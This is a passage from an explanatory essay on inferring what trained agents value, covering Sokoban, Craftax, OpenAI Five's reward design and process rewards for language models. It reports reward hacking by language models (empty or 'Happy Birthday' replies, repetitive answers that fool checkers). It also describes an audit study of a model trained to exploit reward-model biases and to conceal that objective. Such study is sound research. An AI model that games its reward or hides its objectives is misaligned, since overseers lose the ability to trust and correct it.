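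But failed steering doesn't prove that a representation is absent. In a follow-up paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected every channel by hand and found 59 that hold the planned paths. Editing the channels for the agent's own movement changed its action in 53.2 per cent of cases, compared with 20.7 per cent for the earlier probe under its most favourable measure. The probe had given weight to channels that were merely correlated with the plan. Erasing what the 59 channels had stored from the previous step reduced the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, while doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5 per cent.

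The connections between these channels show how the network makes a plan. Paths grow from the boxes and the targets until they meet. Walls produce negative activations that spread back along a path and erase dead ends. When two directions compete for the same square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

### What the Sokoban agent is planning for

Taufeeque and colleagues studied a network trained on a shaped reward: 10 for finishing a level, 1 for each box placed on a target, −1 for each box removed from one, and −0.1 for every step. With their discount factor of 0.97, leaving a box on a target for a while before removing it gains the equivalent of 0.03 per step. This is less than the step penalty, so the agent can't profit from pushing a box on and off a target.

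The agent could solve some levels only when given six extra steps to compute at the start. Without them, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. It probably did so because its plan was unfinished, not because it valued a quick bonus more than finishing the level, since the extra steps changed neither its weights nor the reward. This still doesn't show whether the agent wants to finish the level or wants boxes on targets, because a level is finished exactly when every box is on a target.

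The agent also tended to walk in circles without touching a box, although every step reduces the reward by 0.1. Giving it six idle steps at the start eliminated about 75 per cent of the early circles, so the circling is apparently a means of giving the network time to compute. Yet a probe trained to detect whether the agent was circling did poorly, with an F1 score of 31.0, so the network may not represent the circling at all. Training can reinforce a behaviour because it is useful to the agent, even if the agent does not represent that use.

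The follow-up describes the network as a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that pursues goals by internal reasoning. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the activations in the path channels work somewhat like a value function, and that this learnt value differs from the training reward. The reward penalises every step, but the channels do not record how long a path is. The agent usually takes the shorter path because paths grow at a limited speed and the shorter one connects first. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

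Inverse reinforcement learning on the agent's ordinary play would probably infer a penalty for each step. That penalty would summarize the agent's behaviour fairly, but the network contains no preference for speed of the kind the penalty suggests. The case for calling the agent a mesa-optimizer is strong if the claim is that it plans. The case is weaker if the claim is about its terminal goals, because a plan that ends at the targets would look the same whether the agent valued filling them for its own sake or as a means to something else.

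The critic adds little evidence about the agent's goals. In the earlier study, Taufeeque and colleagues used a probe to predict the critic's output almost perfectly from activations averaged over the whole board. They think the probe was indirectly counting the squares the agent would still step on. They also looked for separate values for rival plans and found none.

### Many achievements in Craftax

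Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, has many kinds of outcome to plan for, whereas Sokoban has one. The player gathers resources, crafts tools and fights monsters, and earns a reward for each of a series of achievements. Many achievements are also means to later ones. For example, the player earns a reward for first collecting wood, then needs wood to make a crafting table and a pickaxe. A trained agent that gathers wood raises the same question as one that collects coins.

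In an exploratory study, a researcher trained a transformer with about 5 million weights on a billion steps of Craftax and then tried to give it different goals. The network received recent observations as well as the current one. The researcher first trained linear probes to predict the next achievement, the next item the agent would gather, the next item it would craft and the next square it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but probes trained on the raw observation were about as accurate, because what the player can see and is carrying usually makes the next sensible step obvious. Steering with the probes' weights did not make the agent pursue other goals.

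The evidence is too weak to support the researcher's conclusion that the agent does not appear to represent explicit goals. An agent that did represent its next goal could produce the same probe results if the goal usually followed from the observation. The failed steering is stronger evidence, but the Sokoban probes show that a probe can miss the activations that matter. An informative probe test would need pairs of situations that look alike but in which the agent goes on to do different things.

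The second attempt changed the weights. The researcher trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps, each on a new reward, with a strong penalty for changing the weights. The new rewards were for tasks such as killing cows, making torches, gathering coal and placing stone on water. The researcher then transplanted only the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01 to 1 per cent of the network, was enough for the original agent to do as well on the new reward as the fully retrained copy.

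Three further findings suggest that these weights had something to do with particular tasks:

- The weights for hunting zombies overlapped considerably with those for hunting skeletons, which calls for similar skills.
- Retraining on the same reward in five different sets of levels changed many of the same weights each time, far more than chance would produce.
- When the researcher transplanted the weights for two tasks together, the agent mostly pursued both.

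The researcher thinks the agent has goal-specific reflexes that can be strengthened or weakened. For instance, gathering coal may depend on responses to coal that the transplant strengthens. The study found no general ability to reason over long periods that could be redirected to a new goal. It also did not determine whether the transplanted weights evaluate actions against a goal or only strengthen these reflexes.

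Another reason the transplants leave the original agent's values uncertain is that the weights came from copies rewarded for the new task. A successful transplant therefore shows that a small change can redirect the agent, but not that the agent already had that goal. For example, placing stone on water was not an achievement in the original game, although it can help the player get around. A useful control would be to repeat the transplant with a task that was neither rewarded nor useful in the original training. If that took just as few weights, the small number would be weak evidence about the goals the agent had before.

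### An internal test for the coin game

Steering could improve on the devaluation experiment for the coin game, because it leaves all the network's weights as they are.

Suppose an investigator finds activations that distinguish an open exit from a locked one, and shows that the agent walks straight out when the exit is open and there is no coin. The investigator then puts the agent in an ordinary maze with a locked exit and edits those activations to "open". As in the earlier test with a real open exit, only an agent that wants coins purely as a means should walk past the coin to the door. The reverse edit, from "open" to "locked", should make that agent collect a coin it would otherwise ignore.

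The investigator would need to compare the first edit with random edits of the same size, and to repeat it in a locked maze with no coin. If the agent doesn't walk to the exit there, the edit has failed to make the agent represent the exit as open, and the investigator couldn't infer anything about what the agent wants from its fetching the coin in the main test.

To test whether the agent pursues coins as an end or by reflex, an investigator could look for a planned route to a spare coin when the exit really is open, then edit the network's activations so that the far end of the route registers as blocked. A planning agent should set off a different way, while an agent with a simple reflex should take the same first step as before. The Sokoban studies suggest that this experiment is feasible in a small network whose activations are laid out like the board. In a larger network without that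 layout, finding the right activations to edit may be the hardest part.

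## OpenAI Five as a worked case

In April 2019 OpenAI Five, a program trained by reinforcement learning, beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2. Its training reward gave points for winning, but also for collecting gold, destroying towers and much else. OpenAI published the full reward and some evidence about the network, but not the tests that could show whether the program valued winning or valued gold and kills.

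Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five players, who each control one character, called a *hero*. The teams have bases in opposite corners of the map, and a team wins by destroying the *ancient*, the main building in the other team's base. Three paths called *lanes*, lined with defensive towers, connect the bases. Weak computer-controlled soldiers called *creeps* continually march down the lanes, and heroes earn gold and experience by killing them. Gold buys items that make a hero stronger, so it corresponds to the coin in the coin game, while destroying the ancient corresponds to reaching the exit.

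*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI Five's network, which had about 159 million weights, learnt over ten months by playing against itself and its older versions. A copy of the network controlled each of the five heroes. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or roughly 20,000 actions per hero. A hand-written script chose which items to buy, so the network could collect gold and benefit from it without representing what gold is for.

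### Reading the reward

Appendix G of the paper lists 21 rewarded events. These matter most here:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Whole team |
| Taking the enemy ancient from full health to zero | 5 | Whole team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5, depending on the tower | Whole team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Whole team |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | That hero |
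| Gaining one unit of experience | 0.002 | That hero |
| Dying | −1 | That hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | That hero |

Despite the −0.6 in the last row, OpenAI Five earned a net reward for a kill, because a kill also brought a lot of gold and experience, which had positive weights. An analyst who read the weights one at a time would wrongly conclude that OpenAI discouraged kills.

Berner and colleagues modelled the reward loosely on potential-based shaping, which never changes the best policy, but they acknowledge that "the guarantees therein do not apply here". For example, a hero keeps the reward for gold after spending or losing the gold, and can earn the reward repeatedly because new creeps keep arriving. The reward for health is closer to potential-based shaping, since a hero loses reward when it is hurt and regains it when it heals. Each tower can be destroyed only once, but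 the reward for destroying it is not taken back at the end of the game.

OpenAI then subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's own, so that one team's gain was the other's loss. Without this correction, two copies of the same network could both have earned high rewards by ignoring each other and collecting gold.

OpenAI also multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play. Heroes become much more powerful as the game goes on and earn more reward, so without the decay the late game would have dominated training.

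The last adjustment, *team spirit*, controls how far heroes share their rewards. If hero i earns ρᵢ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

At τ = 0 each hero receives only its own reward, and at τ = 1 all five receive the same reward. OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during training, because heroes learn basic skills faster when their reward depends mostly on their own actions.

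### What a win was worth

Comparing gold with winning also requires the discount factor, which Berner and colleagues express as a *horizon* H, measured in seconds of game time. A reward t seconds away counts for about e^(−t/H) of its full amount.

Take minute 30 of a game that the team will win at minute 40, and leave out team spirit and the subtraction of enemy rewards. With a horizon of 180 seconds, the win is worth

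5 × e^(−600/180) ≈ 0.18

and a unit of gold collected now is worth

0.006 × 0.6³ ≈ 0.0013

So about 140 gold is worth more than the win. OpenAI later lengthened the horizon to 840 seconds, which raises the value of the win to 2.45 and the amount of gold needed to exceed it to about 1,900.

| Event | Worth at minute 30 |
|---|---|
| 100 gold now | 0.13 |
| Dying now | −0.22 |
| Destroying one of the most valuable towers now | 0.97 |
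| Winning at minute 40, 180-second horizon | 0.18 |
| Winning at minute 40, 840-second horizon | 2.45 |

With the shorter horizon, the penalty for a single death is larger than the value of the win. A hero seldom has to choose between gold and a certain win, but it often has to choose between gold and a better chance of winning. An action that lowered the chance of winning by 10 percentage points would raise the shaped return if it brought more than 14 gold under the shorter horizon, or more than 190 under the longer one.

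The adjustments shift the balance towards winning. Subtracting the enemies' reward makes a loss count as −5, so the difference between winning and losing is 10. With a team spirit of 1, a hero receives only a fifth of the reward for the gold it collects but still receives the full reward for winning. Together, these two adjustments raise the 1,900 gold to about 19,000. With the 180-second horizon and a team spirit of 0.3, the same calculation gives about 360. By the end, training therefore put far more weight on winning than it had earlier.

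Early in a game, even the longer horizon gives little weight to winning. At minute 5 of the same 40-minute game, again without the team adjustments, the win is worth about 90 gold with the longer horizon and less than 0.01 gold with the 180-second horizon. The network must therefore have learnt how to play the opening minutes mostly from the shaping.

Once the team can destroy the ancient, the reward favours finishing the game. Suppose a hero could either win at minute 40 or go on collecting gold for ever without winning. Even ignoring the reward for damaging the ancient, the hero would do better by never winning only if it collected more than about 790 gold a minute with the 840-second horizon, or about 2,500 with the 180-second horizon. The short horizon makes an immediate win very attractive compared with a long stream of gold, although it also makes a distant win almost worthless.

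These figures describe the training signal. They show that the best policy for the shaped reward could differ from the best policy for winning, and that the difference should have shrunk as OpenAI changed the settings, but they don't show what the network pursued. It may have learnt early in training to want gold and kept that preference, as Brown and Young's maze agents kept seeking objects from an earlier stage. It may equally have learnt that gold helps it to win, or learnt only a set of responses to creeps, towers and enemies.

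### Signs in its play

An OpenAI team member found that replacing 128 of the network's learnt parameters with zeros made it win about 55 per cent of games against the unaltered version. Random changes to the same parameters always made it worse. Berner and colleagues believe that training had missed this improvement because it left the shaped reward about the same. This is direct evidence that training did not always push towards winning. It is weak evidence about the network's goals, since no agent can choose its own weights.

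At one stage, all five heroes stayed together in one lane and fought whoever came. This earned more reward in the short term but lost the resources of the other lanes. An observer might have concluded that the agent loved fighting. OpenAI responded by randomly assigning heroes to lanes in training games and subtracting 0.15 from the reward for each second a hero spent outside its assigned lane, equal to the reward for earning 25 gold. A later comparison showed that this had helped little, so the habit may have faded with further training anyway.

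The final agent attacked in large groups when it was well ahead, and avoided fights and gathered resources when it was behind. An agent that wanted gold only as a means to winning would play this way, but an agent that maximised the shaped reward would do much the same. When a team is behind, fights tend to end in deaths, which reduce reward, and killing creeps is a safer way to get it. When the team is ahead, it can destroy towers, which are worth more than creeps.

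The same problem affects an observation in OpenAI's (2018) announcement of an earlier version. The agent gave up gold from creeps to group together and attack towers, which OpenAI took as support for its belief that the system was optimising over a long horizon. But under the weights in Appendix G, even the lowest-weighted tower gives every hero on the team as much reward as 375 gold. The choice shows that the agent could pass up a small reward for a larger one a little later, but that larger reward need not have been winning.

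### The agent trained only on winning

OpenAI also trained an agent at a small scale without shaping, rewarding it only for the result of the game. OpenAI lengthened the horizon to an hour for this agent, because with a horizon of 180 seconds the result would hardly have counted until the last few minutes. OpenAI measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating on which random play scores 0 and a player who leads by about 8 points wins 80 per cent of games. The agent reached 155, compared with about 100 for a hand-written bot and 254 for the version of OpenAI Five that beat the champions.

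The developers were surprised by how much the unshaped agent learnt, although it learnt far more slowly than the shaped one. From watching its games, they judged that it played less effectively at the beginning but had learnt to coordinate fights near the end.

The long gap between an opening move and the result is a likelier cause of the weak opening than discounting. Almost 16,000 further actions separate the two, so it is very hard to tell during training how much the move contributed. Discounting can't explain much of the weakness, because with a one-hour horizon, a win 35 minutes away keeps 56 per cent of its weight.

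This run makes it less plausible that OpenAI Five coordinated its fights only because OpenAI had rewarded it for kills and towers, since a network rewarded only for winning also learned to do so. But the paper does not report how much gold the unshaped agent collected, which would help most with the question about gold. If it collected as much as a shaped agent of equal skill, the gold bonus would not be needed to explain the shaped agent's collecting. If it collected much less, the bonus would probably be the cause of the difference, although the longer horizon might also have contributed.

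OpenAI had earlier trained an agent only on winning and losing in a version of the game with one hero on each side. It learnt about ten times more slowly and reached a rating of 70, against 90 for the best agent trained with a shaped reward.

The announcement also describes creep blocking, in which a hero stands in front of its own creeps to slow them down. The developers first taught it with a special reward. Later, a team member left a two-against-two agent training while he was on holiday and found that it had learnt to block creeps without any reward for doing so. An observer who sees an agent block creeps therefore can't tell whether it was ever rewarded for it, and the same may be true of collecting gold.

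### What the agent's memory predicted

OpenAI Five has a memory, a list of 4,096 numbers that the network updates at every step. Berner and colleagues wanted to know whether a hero near a tower was planning to attack it or was only doing as much damage as possible in the next few seconds. They trained small additional networks to use this memory to predict future events, such as whether the team would win and whether a hero would help destroy a particular building.

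*Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (Raiman, Zhang and Wolski, 2019) describes the method more fully. Training used slices of play about 34 seconds long, so most slices ended before the event to be predicted. The researchers filled the gap with the predictor's own estimate at the end of the slice, much as a critic learns from its estimate of the next state. For a tower, the correct output is 1 just before it falls and is multiplied by 1 − 1/900 for each step further back. The output should therefore be about 0.61 for a tower that will fall in a minute, or 450 steps.

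During the first match against the champions, the predictors indicated an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later OpenAI Five was about to destroy them. In the second match, the predictors indicated an attack on a tower as OpenAI Five approached it, but the prediction disappeared when an enemy hero came to defend the tower. Raiman and colleagues conclude that the agent planned its objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead.

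The predictions are impressive, but they do not show that the agent planned its attacks. Raiman and colleagues also predicted when the enemy would destroy the agent's own buildings, and these predictions kept improving until the end of training. The agent was not planning the enemy's attacks, so its memory must contain forecasts of things it does not intend. The predictions about its own attacks might be forecasts of the same kind, based on where the heroes are and which way they are walking. The researchers did not compare their predictors with ones trained on the raw observations, which would have shown how much the memory added.

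Even if the agent did plan its attacks on towers, it might have wanted the towers for their reward or as steps towards the ancient. In one episode from the first match, the heroes were attacking a tower when a few enemies arrived to save it, and most of the heroes left to chase the enemies a fair distance away. The chase seems to suggest that the agent wanted kills more than the tower's reward or progress towards the ancient, but it also fits a desire to win. The whole team receives the reward for a tower, so a hero loses nothing by leaving if the tower falls anyway, and driving off the defenders helps to bring it down.

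The other predictors only read the memory, but the win predictor also changed the agent. During training it passed a small *gradient*, the signal that adjusts weights, back into the main network, which directly encouraged the memory to hold information about who would win. That information might have been there anyway, because the critic has to predict the reward for winning. Either way, finding it there doesn't show that the agent acted on it.

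In 2019, OpenAI trained a second agent, called Rerun, from scratch. Early in training, Rerun still played poorly, but its win predictor could already roughly identify which situations led to victory.

OpenAI used the win predictor to choose heroes before each match. Teams take turns choosing, and a program searched the about 4.9 million possible line-ups from a pool of 17 heroes for the choice with the best predicted chance of winning against the opponents' best replies. That program pursued winning in a plain sense because its objective was written in the code, as it was in the modified Stockfish. The network that then played the game had no such objective written into it.

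### Was a rough reward good enough?

Some people have drawn an encouraging lesson from a bug in OpenAI Five. The version that beat amateur teams in 2018 received a large negative reward for reaching level 25, which heroes reach only late in long games. In *Jsevillamol's Shortform*, Jsevillamol (2021) notes that many people expect small errors in a goal to grow when a system optimises for it, yet this agent performed well with a badly flawed reward. The post calls the example "hardly conclusive" and suggests deliberately distorting a reward to see how much distortion is needed before behaviour breaks down. A reply adds that the many other shaped rewards may have helped the agent perform well.

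The example is good evidence that an agent can become skilful with a rough reward, but much weaker evidence that the agent's goals were unaffected. If a team usually wins or loses before its heroes reach level 25, an agent averse to reaching that level will have nearly the same record as one that isn't. OpenAI's published comparison can't isolate the effect either, because the corrected version also fixed other bugs, such as crashes during training. One could test for the aversion by placing a hero just below level 25, near creeps that would give it enough experience to level up, and seeing whether it stays away from them.

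OpenAI Five also succeeded partly because its developers watched for problems. They set most of the reward at the start and changed it little, but they added the lane penalties after seeing the heroes crowd together. They could also check performance independently of the shaped reward, using the record of wins against other agents and people. A designer with only the shaped reward would not have noticed that the version with 128 zeros was better.

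When OpenAI trained Rerun, an item called the Divine Rapier reduced the agent's reward and skill, and training recovered only after OpenAI banned the item. The Rapier falls to the ground when its owner dies, and anyone can pick it up. Berner and colleagues suspect that this made rewards too erratic for the critic to predict at a stage when heroes still kept much of their own reward. The original agent had encountered the item only after team spirit reached 1.

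After the championship match, OpenAI let the public play against the agent for four days, and it won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games. According to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*, the only team to win ten games in a row did so by consistently split-pushing, or attacking in several lanes at once. Vice's *We Will Win* reports that players who studied another human victory noticed that the bots never tried to "deny" their doomed towers by destroying them before the enemy could.

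An agent might well lose to split-pushing because it cared more about fights than about buildings, or because it wanted to win but had rarely met the tactic in self-play. The failure to deny towers might come from the reward, if the enemy was rewarded for a tower's destruction regardless of which side landed the last hit, or the agent might never have discovered the move. The losses show where to look for a wrong goal, but they don't distinguish a wrong goal from a gap in skill.

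### The tests nobody ran

Neither paper reports putting the agent in a situation where winning, gold and kills called for different actions. Creeps are awkward for this purpose, because killing them also brings experience and clears the way to the enemy base. Bounty runes, which give gold to a hero that picks them up, are closer to the coins in the coin game. One could have run the following tests on the finished network:

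| Situation | If it wants to win | If it wants gold or kills as ends | If it has only reflexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The enemy ancient is almost destroyed, its defenders return in 30 seconds, and a rune lies the other way | Attacks the ancient | Fetches the rune | Fetches the rune |
| Gold can buy nothing more, and fetching a rune means abandoning an attack | Continues the attack | Fetches the rune | Fetches the rune |
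| As above, but trees block the usual path to the rune | Continues the attack | Finds another way to the rune | Stops at the trees |
| A wounded enemy flees while the team's own ancient is under attack | Returns to defend | Chases the enemy | Chases the enemy |

The predictions in the table are for agents with a single aim. An agent that wanted both gold and victory would behave in a way somewhere between them, and varying the amount of gold in the rune would show how it weighed the two. At minute 40, with the 840-second horizon and without the team adjustments, delaying the win by ten seconds loses as much reward as about 76 gold brings. If the delay didn't put the win at risk, an agent that maximised the shaped reward would make the detour for 100 gold but not for 50. An agent that made it for only 10 gold would be giving up reward, either because it wanted the gold or by reflex.

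Each test needs a control. In the first, the experimenter would remove the rune and check that the hero attacks the ancient. In the second, the network's inputs must indicate that gold has become useless. One of those inputs is the next item on the script's shopping list, so the experimenter could leave that entry empty, but an empty entry would never have appeared in training, and the network might not treat it as a sign that gold is useless. The experimenter would also have to remove the option of spending gold to revive a dead hero immediately.

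OpenAI could have investigated what the gold bonus caused by retraining the agent with bonuses of different sizes and repeating these tests. Detours that grew with the bonus would suggest that the bonus caused them. If agents trained without the bonus made equal detours, that would suggest the cause was gold's usefulness in training. The full system was far too expensive to train repeatedly, but OpenAI ran many week-long experiments at about an eighth of Rerun's scale to study things like batch size, and could have used the same set-up for this.

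The win predictor could be used to test whether the network's estimate of its chances guides its play. Researchers could alter the part of the network's memory that the predictor reads, so that a nearly won game registers as an even one, and make random alterations as a control. If the targeted alteration made the heroes stop attacking and go back to gathering resources, the estimate would be guiding their play, as one would expect of an agent that gathers gold in order to win. If their play did not change, either the agent does not use this estimate to choose its actions, or the alteration missed the copy it uses.

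## Language models rewarded for intermediate steps

When developers reward a language model only for its final answer to a maths problem, they face the same credit assignment problem as with OpenAI Five. Developers have therefore tried rewarding the written steps as well. As a result, a model that carefully checks its work may do so because checking leads to right answers, because it values checking, or out of habit.

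### Scoring the answer or the steps

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, distinguish two kinds of trained scorer, an *outcome reward model*, which scores a response once after its last step, and a *process reward model*, which scores each step. When the correct answer is known, a simple program can replace the outcome model and give 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Developers call this a *verifiable reward*.

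Suppose the question is how far a train goes in two and a half hours at 60 kilometres an hour, and a model writes three steps:

1. Distance is speed multiplied by time.
2. 60 × 2.5 = 120.
3. The train goes 120 kilometres.

The outcome reward is 0, because the answer should be 150. A process reward model might give 1 for the first step and 0 for the other two, which shows where the solution went wrong. If the model had reached 150 through two mistakes that cancelled out, it would have received the full outcome reward but low process rewards.

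In the terms used for games, the outcome reward is the task reward and the process rewards are shaping rewards. The response that earns the highest outcome reward may not earn the highest process rewards.

### Rewarding progress

Setlur and colleagues argue that a step's reward should measure how much the step helps, even if the step is trivial or wrong. They define *progress* as the change in the chance of reaching the right answer:

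progress = P(success after the step) − P(success before it)

They estimate these chances by having a model, which they call the *prover*, complete the solution many times from each point. Suppose the prover solves the train problem half the time from the start.

| Response | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | Total progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends with 120 km | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.5 |
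| Ends with 150 km | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | +0.5 |

This is potential-based shaping with the prover's chance of success as the potential and no discounting. The potential isn't zero at the end, as the rule for episodes normally requires, but here that does no harm, because the final potential is the outcome itself. If the designer multiplies progress by a weight α and adds it to the outcome reward, the whole response earns

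outcome + α(outcome − starting chance) = (1 + α) × outcome − α × starting chance

The model can't change the chance of success at the start, so the same policies are best with and without the progress reward. A step that merely restates the question earns about nothing because it leaves the chance of success unchanged. If the reward were the chance of success itself, the model could collect it again with every restatement, much as Marklund and colleagues' agent did by staying in a high-value state.

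However, Setlur and colleagues' training rule lacks this guarantee. It credits each step with the expected outcome plus α times the progress made on that step, but leaves out progress gained or lost in later steps. Suppose a trained model would succeed 80 per cent of the time after step A and 90 per cent after step B, while the prover would succeed 70 per cent of the time after A and 40 per cent after B. With α = 1, A scores 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5 and B scores 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3, before subtracting the prover's chance at the start, which is the same for both. Training would favour A, although B leads to more right answers. If the rule also counted later progress, A's extra credit for progress would cancel out, because a higher chance now leaves less to gain afterwards.

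The rule gives up the guarantee but provides a signal that the outcome reward lacks. Setlur and colleagues note that if the model acts as its own prover, the progress reward produces the same update as the outcome reward alone. A very weak or very strong prover shows little progress, because it fails or succeeds wherever it starts. They found that a prover somewhat weaker than the model in training can still help it. In experiments with Google's Gemma 2 models, reinforcement learning with progress rewards needed a fifth to a sixth as many samples as training on an outcome model, and accuracy was more than 6 per cent higher.

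The prover also matters when judging what such a model values. A model trained with a weak prover might spell out steps it doesn't need itself, because the prover does better when they are written down. An observer could easily mistake this for a concern for clarity.

### When a model exploits the step scores

Standard reinforcement learning adds up the rewards for all the steps. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) uses a nine-step response from its training runs to show how this goes wrong. The first three steps were preliminary thinking, and the other six were an attempted solution that contained errors. Ignoring the baseline that the method normally subtracts, training makes a step more likely if the total reward from that step onwards is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

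| Step | Score | Sum from this step on | Softened minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (thinking) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (thinking) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (thinking) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

When the step rewards are summed, training strengthens all the thinking steps and weakens every step of the attempt, including the correct ones. The three thinking steps alone would have scored 2.71, compared with 2.54 for the whole response, so the model would have earned more by stopping before it tried to solve the problem. It could also have earned nearly a point for each extra thinking step, and nothing later would have taken those points away.

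Cheng and colleagues propose judging a response by its worst step instead. The last column uses a smoothed version of this method that gives low scores more weight. All nine steps become less likely, and the largest reduction is at step 5, the first with a negative score.

For the experiment, they trained a process reward model on human judgements of whether individual steps were correct, then used it to train three small models on about 8,000 maths problems. The table gives the average score of one of these models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on five maths benchmarks.

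| Reward in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 39.5 |
| Summed step scores, with or without some verifiable rewards | about 30, after 80 updates |
| Worst-step scores only | 49.3 |
| Verifiable rewards only | 48.3 |
| Worst-step scores, plus verifiable rewards on a tenth of the problems | 53.3 |

With summed scores, training collapsed after 25 updates. When the same kind of scores were combined differently, the model improved by about ten points instead of getting worse. The advantage of the mixed reward is less certain than it looks, because almost all of its lead over the other two successful versions comes from one of the five benchmarks, although it also came out ahead on the other two models.

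Worst-step scoring only delayed the problem. After 270 updates, the model trained without verifiable rewards began to give empty replies or ones such as "Thank you" and "Happy Birthday". The scorer gives these openings high scores because it processes text from left to right and has no information about whether a solution will follow. The 49.3 in the table comes from the best copy of the model saved during training.

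Verifiable rewards can also mislead. In another run, with the process rewards doubled, the model began writing long, repetitive responses that the answer checker still marked correct, and training collapsed within five updates. Giving these responses a reward of 0 didn't help much, because the model learnt forms of repetition that the researchers' detector missed.

Newer methods often link the two rewards. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, lists Posterior-GRPO, a code-generation method in which the reward for reasoning depends on the result of running the code.

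The reward explains why training produced a model that only thinks, but not whether the model values thinking over answers or is acting on a verbal habit. One test would be to give the model a problem it can solve at once and tell it that only the final answer counts. A model that wanted a high score and believed the instruction should answer, while a habit of opening with long reflections would probably persist. It would be hard to give OpenAI Five such an instruction.

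### Goals that no reward taught

OpenAI Five began with random weights, so whatever it pursued came from its training in the game. A language model first goes through *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict an enormous amount of human text, much of it about people pursuing goals. Pretraining can therefore supply preferences that no designer rewarded. One language model tended to pick up useless keys in a grid, and that tendency may have come from pretraining.

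Pretraining also gives a language model the concept of reward, which matters for the dispute over whether agents come to want reward itself. A trained model can adjust its outputs to feedback in the conversation without any change to its weights. The survey of reward models counts this as a separate form of exploitation.

Comparing models trained with and without a bonus is therefore not enough. If both versions take detours for keys, the cause may be neither the bonus nor the usefulness of keys during training, because the model may have had this tendency before reinforcement learning. The investigator also has to test that earlier model.

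### Recovering the reward from what a model writes

Outsiders seldom see the reward a company used to train its model, which makes inverse reinforcement learning attractive. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried it on two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million weights. They first trained the models to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then looked for a reward function that scored non-toxic outputs above toxic ones, with a heavier penalty for ranking a pair the wrong way round.

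On 500 test sentences, the recovered rewards distinguished toxic from non-toxic text with 84 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger. Joselowitz and colleagues also used these rewards to train fresh models. The original training had cut the smaller model's probability of toxic output from 12.4 to 6.7 per cent. Training on the recovered reward cut it to 6.2 per cent, a difference well within the variation between runs. For the larger model, training on either reward only reduced the probability from 23.7 per cent to about 22.

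These results are encouraging for someone who needs a toxicity detector. They are weaker evidence that the method could uncover an unknown objective, because the researchers knew what they were looking for and drew their training examples from sentences already labelled toxic or non-toxic. The recovered rewards were even slightly more accurate than the classifier used as the original reward. An auditor would want a reconstruction that includes the original's mistakes, since a model might exploit them.

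Joselowitz and colleagues also saw the ambiguity that the theory predicts. Their 60 rounds of fitting produced 60 reward functions, and eight of the good ones classified text about equally well but assigned quite different amounts of reward. Some mostly punished toxic sentences, while others mostly rewarded harmless ones. The researchers regard this as a strength because a developer can choose the version that suits the purpose, but it is a limitation for someone trying to find out which reward a particular model was trained on.

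A more recent method, *IR³* (2026), compares a tuned model with the version before tuning. It assumes that tuning raised the probability of each response according to its reward:

P(response after tuning) ∝ P(response before tuning) × exp(reward)

In *IR³*, if tuning makes one response four times as likely and leaves another's likelihood unchanged, the first gets a reward higher by log 4, or about 1.39. The method estimates these rewards by training a network to pick out the tuned model's response from a set whose other responses all come from the earlier version. *IR³* notes that several rewards can lead to the same policy, and it doesn't try to recover the exact one used in training.

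The comparison measures only what tuning changed, so it leaves out any tendencies the model already had. If a model picked up useless keys as often before tuning as afterwards, the method would assign no reward to keys. This result would correctly describe the effect of tuning but misrepresent what the model is inclined to do.

### An audit of a planted objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a model an objective and asked other researchers to identify that objective. They first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 biases of the reward models used to train AI assistants. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. They then held back a few of these biases, rewarded the model for exploiting the rest, and trained it not to reveal what it was doing.

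The model went on to exploit the biases the researchers had held back. A reflex to add chocolate can't explain this, since exploiting those biases had never been rewarded. The model had apparently learnt a more general rule, to do whatever it believes reward models like, and combined it with what it had read. This is the same kind of evidence as we get when an agent goes to a plain tile after learning that a machine there dispenses coins.

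Four teams who knew nothing about the training then examined the model. Three identified the objective by searching the training data, trying unusual prompts and analyzing the network's activations. The fourth team failed to identify it because they could only converse with the model, without access to its weights or training data.

One team's failure is weak evidence about what conversation can reveal, and a more skilful or luckier team might have succeeded. The designers could confirm the objective from behaviour alone because they knew to check for the held-back biases, whereas the fourth team also had to come up with the hypothesis. Access to the data probably helped more here than it would in most audits, since the documents described the biases openly. The training data wouldn't usually describe a preference that emerged from a flawed reward.

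### A judgement about motive

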